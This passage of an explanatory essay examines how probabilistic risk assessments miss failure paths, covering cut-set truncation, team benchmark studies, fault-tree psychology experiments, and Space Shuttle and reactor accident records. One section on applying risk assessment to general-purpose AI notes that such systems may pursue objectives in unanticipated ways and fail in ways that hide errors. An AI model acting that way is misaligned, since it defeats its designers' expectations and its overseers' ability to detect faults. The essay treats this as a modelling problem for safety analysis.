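| 1 in 100 million | 0.000075 | 75% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000075 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 100% |

Analysts usually check the cutoff by lowering it until the total stops changing. In this example, an analyst who lowered it from one in 100 million to one in a billion would see no change and might reasonably stop, with a quarter of the risk still missing. In a real model the frequencies are more spread out, so the total would normally rise gradually as the cutoff is lowered.

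Truncation does more damage when the analyst uses the model to assess a particular fault. If an inspector finds one of the minor faults in a safeguard, that path leads to an accident 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, a hundred times more often than before. But with the cutoff at one in 10 million, the software has kept no cut set that contains the fault, so it will report that the fault makes no difference unless it regenerates the list of cut sets.

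Epstein and Rauzy's *Can We Trust PSA?* (2005) gives a more extreme example. Suppose the software keeps a thousand cut sets, each with a probability of one in a billion, and discards a million, each with a probability of one in 100 billion. The ones it keeps add up to 0.000001 and the ones it discards to 0.00001, so the true total is eleven times the reported one (the paper rounds this to ten). Epstein and Rauzy thought most practitioners largely ignored the problem.

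### Comparison with exact calculation

For years nobody could check how much truncation mattered in a large model, because the only available programs all used it. Epstein and Rauzy used a different technique, the binary decision diagram. It breaks a fault tree down one component at a time. If a component fails with probability p, then

P(system fails) = p × P(system fails if the component has failed) + (1 − p) × P(system fails if the component works)

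The program applies the same rule to each remaining component in turn. The two cases never overlap, so their probabilities add exactly, and the program needs neither a cutoff nor the rare-event approximation. However, the diagram can take up enormous memory. The two researchers found a way to rewrite one large model so that it would fit in memory.

The model covered a loss of outside power at a Japanese nuclear plant and had 181 accident sequences, which are the branches of its event tree. Epstein presented the results to a subcommittee of the NRC's safety advisers (NRC, *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, 2007). The cut-set method had underestimated the frequency of 53 sequences and overestimated that of the other 128. Nine of the underestimates were at least 50 per cent below the exact value. The order of the sequences, from most to least likely, was also different when the exact values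 were used.

Epstein attributed underestimates to truncation and overestimates to the rare-event approximation, which gives too high a total when failures are common. Errors can also arise when a sequence includes safeguards that work. For example, a sequence may specify that the first pump fails and the second runs. If both pumps use the same power supply, losing that supply can't cause this sequence, because the second pump would have stopped too. Software that accounts only for failures may still include the power loss as a cause.

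The subcommittee was not entirely convinced. One member, John Stetkar, asked whether the sequences with the largest errors were too rare for the errors to matter much, and Epstein could not remember. The chairman, George Apostolakis, asked why he should not just look at the 100 largest cut sets. Looking at only those works for a system like Jahanian's, where one pair of valves accounts for nearly all the risk, but in the detailed version of the example plant they account for only about 27 per cent of the risk.

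Epstein and Rauzy warned against drawing definitive conclusions from one model. Their result is good evidence that the cut-set method can rank sequences wrongly. More than two thirds of the errors were on the cautious side, so it is poor evidence that the method makes plants look much safer than they are. Nusbaumer (2007) made a similar comparison in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, with about 3,650 basic events. The usual method was accurate for accidents that begin inside the plant, but it failed for external events and for releases after core damage, where the individual probabilities are much higher.

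Truncation is also the easiest kind of omission to fix, because the deleted cut sets are still in the model and analysts can recover them with a faster computer. By contrast, studying a hazard that the analyst left outside the boundary takes people and time.

### Different teams, the same plant

If the search methods were reliable, separate teams studying the same plant would find mostly the same paths and give them similar probabilities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, tested this in a series of benchmark exercises in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) describes four of these exercises, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability, and whole event sequences.

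*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) covers the second. Ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, and each had to identify, model and quantify the failures that the system's parts might share. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error. The last exercise combined the other subjects by following accidents from an initiating event to damage at the plant.

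Because the teams all analyzed the same plant, any disagreement had to come from the analysts, their data or their methods. The organizers hoped the comparisons would lead to procedures everybody could accept. A common procedure would probably reduce the disagreement, but the teams that followed it would also share its omissions. People can miss the same thing even when they work separately, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

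A later European project, ASSURANCE, had seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage facility (Amendola, Christou and Fiori, 2002). The teams diverged as early as hazard identification. Some ranked possible accidents by probability, while others used a deterministic approach, ranking them by severity without estimating their likelihood. The two approaches could produce completely different rankings. Analysts use these rankings to choose which accidents to study in detail, so two teams could start with the same list of hazards and end up modelling different ones.

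American plants provide figures for a less controlled comparison. In 1988 the NRC required every owner to look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and all of them chose to carry out a PRA. Lochbaum complains that the NRC set no minimum standard for these studies, and he compares the results for plants of nearly the same design:

| Plants | Difference in the reported figures |
|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Some events 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway |
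| Watts Bar and Sequoyah | Accident 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, later revised to twice as likely |
| Indian Point 3 and Indian Point 2 | Accident over 25 per cent more likely at Indian Point 3 |

Some of these differences may be real, because plants with the same reactor can have different power supplies, cooling water and procedures. Lochbaum also chose his cases to make a point. But the gap between Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which had the same owner, shrank from a factor of 13 to a factor of two after recalculation. Much of the original gap therefore came from the analysis. An uncertainty range of a factor of five around one plant's estimate is hard to defend when estimates for nearly identical plants can differ by a factor of ten.

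### Systems without a failure history

The search is harder still for a system with no parts list and no accident record. Two recent papers consider whether PRA can work for general-purpose artificial intelligence, which can take on many kinds of task.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the usual approach does not work for modern AI systems. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with separate failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with each new version, and it may find ways to meet its objectives that its designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

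An assessor can use a taxonomy of "aspects" instead of a parts list: what the system can do, what it knows about, what it has access to, and which areas of society it could affect. The assessor traces how each aspect, such as the ability to write software, might lead to harm, and also works backwards from harms to the aspects that would make them possible. Working forwards resembles failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and working backwards resembles a master logic diagram.

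The assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of relying on failure records, and writes down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software tool then combines the estimates into a report card.

Giving a probability as a band avoids claiming precision that nobody can support, but bands widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a dangerous request at between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the chance that the safeguard misses it at between one in 100 and one in ten. The combined chance is then between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Like a PRA's uncertainty range, the bands cover only the failure paths that were listed.

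In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and their own later analysis. They observe that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify in advance how a system can fail. They think this works well for engineered systems with well-understood components, but poorly for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

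Nuclear analysts had a complete set of drawings and still overlooked shared cable rooms, leaky flood barriers and neighbouring reactors. The assumption is therefore probably doubtful in every industry, and much more so for AI, where analysts have no such drawings.

Jackson and colleagues praise the taxonomy and call the framework built on it "robust and defensible". But Wisakanto co-wrote both papers, so their assessment is not independent.

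### Can a taxonomy show that a list is complete?

An analyst can prove that a list of failure paths is complete for a given diagram. Jahanian's safety function has seven components. If each either works or has failed, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and a computer can check every one. This check proves that the diagram has only the seven minimal cut sets. The proof does not cover anything missing from the diagram, such as a flood in the room where the valves are.

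A taxonomy can be complete in the same limited way. Every accident begins either inside the plant or outside it, but those two categories do not help anyone think of a particular accident. More specific categories are more useful, but there is less reason to believe that they cover everything, because people base them on the dangers they already know. Even a listed category may contain paths that nobody has found, as "fire" did before Browns Ferry.

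Combinations cause the same difficulty as in FMEA. If an AI system has 50 aspects, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. An assessor can't examine them all carefully and has to choose which ones to examine, so the problem of screening arises again.

A taxonomy can still show that a list is incomplete. If the category "shutdown for repairs" is empty, the analyst knows where to look next. But an entry in every category shows only that somebody found at least one path in each. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can completely guarantee safety, and recommend leaving an ample margin for unforeseen risks. Jackson and colleagues list coverage of the "risk universe" as an open question.

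## Why people do not notice what a list of failures leaves out

An incomplete list of failure paths would do less harm if readers noticed that something was missing and allowed for it. To test whether people can do this, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed some people a full diagram of the reasons a car might not start and others a version with several main branches removed. Students who saw the shortened version answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist, and experienced mechanics did only somewhat better.

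### A car that will not start

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a seventh line for "All Other Problems". Participants had to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimate how many of the delays each line caused. The numbers had to add up to 100. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. The same three psychologists later reprinted these instructions in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

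Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and other engine problems. A faulty starter motor delays as many trips whether or not the tree lists it, so the percentages that the first group assigned to the missing branches should have moved to "All Other Problems". For the first shortened tree, adding 19.5, 14.4 and 5.1 per cent to the original 7.8 per cent for "other" gives 46.8 per cent, but the students who saw that tree assigned it 14 per cent.

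The table compares people's answers with two calculated figures. One is what they would say if they forgot the missing branches altogether and divided the 100 delays among the remaining lines in the old proportions. The other is what they would say if they fully allowed for the missing branches.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | If people forget the missing branches | Actual answer | If people allow for them fully |
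|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost as if they had forgotten the causes missing from their tree. They blamed the battery for 43.2 per cent of delays, exactly the figure expected if they had forgotten, and their figures for fuel and other engine problems were within one percentage point of those expected. The students whose tree had no battery branch did a little better, perhaps because a flat battery is an easy cause to remember.

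The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the first shortened one. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems a bit harsh. On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share to "other", and the students 16 per cent. With so few mechanics, the real difference could be larger or smaller.

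All these comparisons use other people's judgements of the full tree as the standard, not repair records. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 41 per cent of delays to the battery, while students who saw it attributed 26 per cent, so at least one group was substantially wrong. The experiment is good evidence that judgements depend on what the chart shows, but it can't establish which chart produced the more accurate ones.

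In a second study the researchers found the same neglect of missing branches. They also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. In the first study the answers had to add up to 100, so any risk people did not assign to "other" went to listed causes such as the battery or the fuel system. The second study, which is closer to the situation in a PRA, had no such constraint, and people left some of the missing risk out of the total.

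### What it costs to give "other" half its due

The mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have had. How much such a mistake matters depends on how much is missing. Suppose somebody knows exactly how often the listed faults occur and has to guess the share of unlisted ones. The total is then

total = listed frequency ÷ (1 − share of "other").

If unlisted failures make up 21.5 per cent of the total, as the mechanics estimated, the total is 1.27 times the listed frequency. With the correct share of 44.1 per cent, it is 1.79 times. The mechanics' figure therefore gives a total about 30 per cent too low, an error that most users of a PRA could accept.

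At the example plant with the missing eleventh path, unlisted risk makes up 91 per cent of the total. A reviewer who assumes half that share, about 45 per cent, will raise the reported 0.0001 accidents a year to only 0.00018. The true figure is 0.0011, about six times higher, even though the reviewer has conceded that nearly half the risk may be missing from the list.

### Splitting a branch in two

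Fischhoff and colleagues also changed how the tree presented the causes it listed. When they split one branch into two, people judged the same set of causes to be more important. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. One possible explanation is that people have to give each main branch its own number and are reluctant to write a very small one, but don't have to give numbers to the details under a branch.

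The person who draws the tree can therefore make a cause seem more or less important without changing any facts about it. A calculation from failure records does not have this weakness. If an analyst splits a path with a frequency of 0.00001 a year into two versions, each half as frequent, the frequencies still add up to 0.00001 a year. But if an expert estimates each frequency by judgement, the sum may well rise.

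### Three explanations

People could be overlooking missing branches for a fairly innocent reason. Sixteen years after the original study, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the shortfall in "other" to people's trust in the fault tree. Such trust would be reasonable, because someone who draws a fault tree would normally include the main causes, so a reader could infer that any missing cause is rare. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation by varying the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and found that participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

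The categories may also be ambiguous. A person who thinks of a corroded cable may file it under "battery" when the tree has no branch for the starting system. That person remembered the cause but put it where the experimenters did not expect it. To test this, Russo and Kolzow looked separately at how people sorted causes into categories. They found that ambiguity adds to the shortfall whenever the designer of a tree can't remove it. For a PRA, this error is less worrying than forgetting a path, because a path filed under the wrong heading still counts towards the total.

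The remaining explanation is that people do not think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow isolated this effect by having people produce causes themselves, and concluded that it broadly threatens the validity of likelihood estimates. Psychologists call the effect availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. People who read "battery" think of flat batteries, but they think of nothing in particular when they read "all other problems".

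Slovic and colleagues illustrate availability with a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die of various causes each year. Their typical estimate for homicide was nearly four times their estimate for diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many people. Newspapers constantly reported homicides but rarely mentioned diabetes deaths. Slovic and colleagues also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst that could happen. He blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". An analyst who compiles a list of initiating events from past accidents faces a similar difficulty in imagining events that have never occurred.

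*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found the neglect again. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not fully allow for the missing branches. In another experiment, participants who had to think of many reasons for failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than participants who had to think of only a few. The group with more reasons to produce found the task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. Later experiments in the paper showed that this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

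A team that searches hard for new failure paths and finds few might also conclude that few remain. That conclusion would be justified if the search were good at finding paths. But people also struggle to think of causes when they know too little about the system, and the two situations probably feel much the same to the team.

### Support theory

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). Standard probability theory assigns a probability to an event, however somebody words it. According to Tversky and Koehler, people instead judge descriptions, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

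P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support. The theory's main assumption is that a broad description usually has less support than its parts have when somebody spells them out. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose an engineer is working out why a pump stopped. "A worn bearing" has a support of 3 and "some other cause" has a support of 1, so the engineer gives the bearing a probability of 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. A colleague then splits "some other cause" into a loss of power, a blocked inlet and a wrongly fitted part, each with a support of 1. The bearing's probability falls to 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the pump.

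Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They gave the doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

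On the long list, the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" received a total of 69 per cent. On the short list, "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but received 50 per cent. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one. The doctors did better than the mechanics, but they still missed more than a quarter of the probability of the unlisted diagnoses, even though appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that spot.

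The wording of a list can change what people do as well as what they estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20 per cent ordered the scan. When it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did.

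Asking about a particular diagnosis could itself hint that the diagnosis is plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the result, but doubt that it explains everything. In an earlier experiment, Tversky and Koehler removed the hint by choosing the question at random. People took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

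The theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, the two judged probabilities add up to 100 per cent. In one test, half of a group of 149 medical students judged the chance that a heart-attack patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78 and 21 per cent, close to the predicted total. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100 per cent and others in which they added up to less. These results count against the exact formula, but not against the finding that people neglect unspecified causes, which rests on separate experiments with students, mechanics and doctors.

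### When spelling things out goes too far

If people underrate whatever a list leaves out, it is tempting to conclude that a longer list always gives a better estimate. Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues shows why it may not. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
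|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. The physicians' average estimate for each outcome was higher than its frequency in the medical literature, so their error here was to assign too much probability to whichever outcome the question named.

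An analyst who asks experts about each failure path separately and adds up their answers could therefore get a total that is too high, much as listing 20 unlikely ways for a project to fail can make it look doomed. The 64 per cent excess can't be assumed to apply to a PRA, because it was found for fairly likely outcomes, not events that happen once in 100,000 years. Still, intuitive estimates in the same analysis can be too high for the listed paths and too low for the unlisted ones, and the two errors may differ in size.

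Tversky and Koehler found that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies, such as how many patients in 100, than when they judge the probability of a single case. This favours PRA, which mostly uses frequencies, but it does not remove the problem, since the car experiment also asked for a number out of 100.

### Feeling certain

People may fail to notice an omission because a judgement based on an incomplete picture can feel just as certain. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in 1,000 answers, but they were wrong nearly one time in five. At odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong one time in ten. A second group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, did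 only somewhat better.

The analyst of the example plant had to avoid gross errors at least 999 times in 1,000 for the reported total to be about right on average. When these participants felt that sure of an answer, it did not mean they were right that often. But they were lay people answering quiz questions, and professionals might know their own limits better.

In one small test, researchers asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers' errors had been independent, seven well-calibrated ranges would all miss only once in 128 tries. But the engineers were all judging the same clay, so one unexpected property could have misled them all. The result is therefore weaker evidence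 than seven independent misses would be.

In laboratory experiments, when people set a range that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, between 20 and 50 per cent of true values fall outside it. Slovic and colleagues write that the *Reactor Safety Study* team used the same procedure to set the bounds on its core-melt estimate.

### From students to risk analysts

The participants in these experiments relied on a chart and their memories, without the search methods, failure records and reviewers that the analyst of a nuclear plant has. A team going through a HAZOP's guide words will find many causes that a student would forget. The students' 14 per cent is therefore not a sound estimate of how much a professional analysis overlooks.

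The students had more in common with the people who read a finished PRA. A plant manager or a regulator receives a tree somebody else drew and has to decide how far to trust it. In some ways their task is harder than the students'. The car chart had a line for "All Other Problems" and a warning that the list was probably incomplete. A PRA's table of results usually has no such line, so its readers have to think to ask what was left out before they can estimate how likely those failures are.

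The inflated figures for the battery and the fuel system are less of a concern in a PRA, because if the frequency of a pipe break comes from operating records, it doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Judgement matters most where there are no records, as with the unlisted paths, and this is also where people were least reliable in the experiments.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. This would have worked well for the car, because the experimenters had the full tree and could name the missing branches, but nobody has the full tree in a PRA. A reviewer can still divide "other" into general kinds of failure, and Slovic and colleagues list several that experts have tended to overlook. One is how parts of a system affect each other. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that a loss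 of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Another is how people respond to a safeguard. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage can rise.

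## What accident records show about missing and underestimated risks

When readers can't see what a risk estimate leaves out, they can sometimes compare it with later accidents, though few systems have had enough accidents for this. The Space Shuttle program lost two crews in 135 flights, and by the end of 2012 three accidents had melted fuel at the world's power reactors. Both records are worse than the best-known early estimates implied. It is harder to tell how much worse, or whether analysts omitted failure paths or underestimated their probability.

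### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

NASA designed the Shuttle using engineering judgement instead of a PRA. It needed numerical risk estimates when it planned to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe carrying plutonium, because American rules required a safety review of any launch of nuclear material. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes where those estimates came from.

The J. H. Wiggins Company published the first study between 1979 and 1982. It found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee in charge of the contract decided that the Shuttle's two boosters would do better, because some of the other rockets' motors dated from 10 to 20 years earlier. The committee assumed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. The study put the chance of losing a Shuttle during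 launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, although at 1 in 1,000 per booster, the two boosters alone would give a chance of 1 in 500.

In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed this work for the US Air Force and called the committee's figures an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels". Robert Weatherwax and his co-authors on the review went back to the launch records and concluded that boosters failed about once in 100 times. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, gives Weatherwax's estimate for the whole Shuttle as about 1 in 35.

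In 1985, NASA's own analysts at the Johnson Space Center put the probability of a fracture in a booster's case or joints at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission (1986), he added that establishing such a low rate would take an inordinate number of tests. But Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that NASA's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000.

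On 28 January 1986, during the Shuttle's 25th flight, hot gas burned through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven astronauts died. Five weeks later NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that even a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 per flight was "probably a little pessimistic". He preferred 1 in 100,000, which he described as "our design objective". If that figure had been right, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000.

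Later estimates were much higher:

| Date | Analysis | Chance of losing the Shuttle or its crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Weatherwax | About 1 in 35 |
| 1988 | New study for the Galileo launch | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar to 1995, but without integrating the Shuttle's elements | 1 in 234 |
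| 2003–2010 | Full-scope PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 1981–2011 | Actual record, 2 losses in 135 flights | About 1 in 68 |

The most optimistic estimate of Shuttle risk after Challenger came five years before NASA lost Columbia in 2003. It covered the Shuttle's elements separately, so it could easily have left out a danger like the foam that struck Columbia's wing.

### NASA's recalculation

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the PRA model from the end of the programme to estimate the risk at earlier stages. The chance of disaster fell from 1 in 12 on the first flight to 1 in 90 by the final flights. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the largest dangers, and then dropped in steps, mostly after accidents.

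According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the Shuttle's risk by about 40 per cent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 per cent. Between the two accidents, the risk rose at one point by about 80 per cent because more debris struck the Shuttle after a directive made NASA stop using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the fuel tank.

Press accounts gave a different figure for the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Florida Today report of a 1 in 9 chance on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. The newspaper probably used an earlier version of the study, since *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) noted that NASA had not yet released the full study.

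Ejection seats may also explain part of the difference. The first four flights had them, and *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes an accident path from Hamlin's paper in which the seats "fail to save the crew". If the seats would have saved the crew in a quarter of accidents, a 1 in 9 chance of an accident would become a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. This is only a guess, but the gap between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

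Both figures may be too high. If the risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 9 per flight and later 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, which it did. At those rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was between two and three, but NASA lost only two Shuttles in all 135 flights.

In 1983, Weatherwax used the records of other rockets to estimate the Shuttle's risk and came within a factor of four of Hamlin's figure. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is true only of the exact risk.

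### Taking hindsight out of the model

Hamlin's figures include what NASA learned from both accidents, so they don't show what a careful analyst would have calculated beforehand. Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove that knowledge from Hamlin's list of the main accident paths for the first flight. They replaced the probabilities of two entries, booster failure and debris strikes during ascent, with those from the latest model, as if the accidents had never revealed these dangers.

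The new values were about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500, and the total fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42, so the two paths had made up nearly three quarters of the risk. Benjamin and colleagues then repeated the exercise for later flights. They found that the actual risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time. Before the 87th, it was about three times the PRA figure.

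Nobody had done a detailed PRA before the 25th flight, so the factor of five comes from comparing two versions of a model. The comparison assumes that an analyst of the time would have considered the original booster joint as reliable as the redesigned one. The committee behind the 1982 study came close to assuming this when it chose 1 in 1,000 per booster. Weatherwax did not make that assumption, and an analyst who followed him would have been wrong by a factor of three or four.

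Hamlin's figure before the Challenger accident was 1 in 10, so the hypothetical analyst would have reported about 1 in 50. The actual record of one loss in 25 flights lies between the two and can't show which is right. Even if 1 in 50 had been correct, the chance of at least one loss by then would have been 40 per cent.

### Known dangers and a missing one

Both accidents followed known failure paths. Engineers knew before Challenger that the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, could fail at low temperatures, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues say NASA underestimated both dangers largely because earlier successes had made it overconfident. NASA had also not properly checked its model of foam damage to the wing's leading edge over the full range of flight conditions.

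The joint in Challenger's booster had a second O-ring as a backup. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, but it had done so on earlier flights, and the damage was related to cold weather. Challenger took off in record cold, and the joint opened farther than its designers had intended. The cold and the wider opening could each affect both seals, and hot gas burned through both. Multiplying separate failure probabilities for the two seals would have underestimated the risk, as it would for two pumps in a basement that floods.

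Orr, who helped verify the Shuttle's flight software, reports that more than 300 errors remained undiscovered at the time of the Challenger accident, though most were probably harmless. His report casts doubt on Benjamin and colleagues' claim that testing had largely eliminated unknown dangers before the first flight.

In July 1984 engineers found an extremely dangerous software error that gave the main computers a 1 in 6 chance of mistiming the commands that release the boosters and the fuel tank. A month earlier, a Shuttle with this error had been six seconds from lift-off when the launch was aborted. If the commands had been mistimed, its crew would have had only about four seconds to switch to a backup computer. NASA corrected the software before that Shuttle flew.

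The Shuttle PRA originally left out flight software. NASA added it partly because of Orr's analysis. The estimated risk from software was 1 in 600 on the first flight and 1 in 4,400 near the end of the program, about 2 per cent of the total estimated risk each time. This omission mattered far less than the two paths that NASA had underestimated. However, the comparison can include only omissions that someone eventually found.

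### Why new rockets fail more often

Unmanned rockets have failed often enough to provide more data. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen had flown at least five times by 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up their first five flights failed (28 per cent). Over the whole period, the 19 systems failed in 251 of 3,665 launches (7 per cent).

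Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in risk to engineers fixing dangers that they had missed or underestimated until a failure revealed them. In the four cases the researchers studied, including the Shuttle, total risk halved after about 40 flights. That figure is a smoothed average, since Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps.

Some of the fall in the failure rate comes from how the two percentages are calculated. Each of the 15 systems contributes five launches to the early figure, but the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets account for 43 per cent of the launches in the overall figure. If every system counts equally, about 9 per cent of launches after the fifth failed, so the fall is roughly threefold instead of fourfold.

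Better materials, manufacturing and launch crews would also have reduced failures, even from causes whose risk engineers had estimated correctly. Benjamin and colleagues allow for this by separating the known risks from the rest. They calculate that the initial risk of Soyuz and Molniya, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, was ten times the known risk. The ratio was three for the American Atlas. Delta's initial risk was about equal to its known risk because its designers had already replaced parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

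These factors are rough. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the initial failure rate from the number of launches it took to produce ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas. They accept that other methods give significantly higher or lower rates. More importantly, most of the rockets never had a PRA, so there is no prediction to compare with the result. If the designers of Atlas expected half of its early launches to fail, they did not underestimate the risk.

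The launch record is therefore strong evidence that new systems are more dangerous than mature ones, but weaker evidence that analysts would have failed to predict the difference. Early successes can also be misleading. The Ukrainian Zenit rocket succeeded on its first five launches and then failed on five of the next 25.

### Three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years

Rasmussen published an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,080 reactor-years. Cores had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that this is about one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

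Chance alone could have produced a difference of this size. At the predicted rate, the expected number of accidents was

15,080 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75.

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k accidents when the expected number is m follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

| Core-melt accidents | Chance if Rasmussen's estimate was right |
|---|---|
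| None | 47% |
| One | 35% |
| Two | 13% |
| Three or more | 4% |

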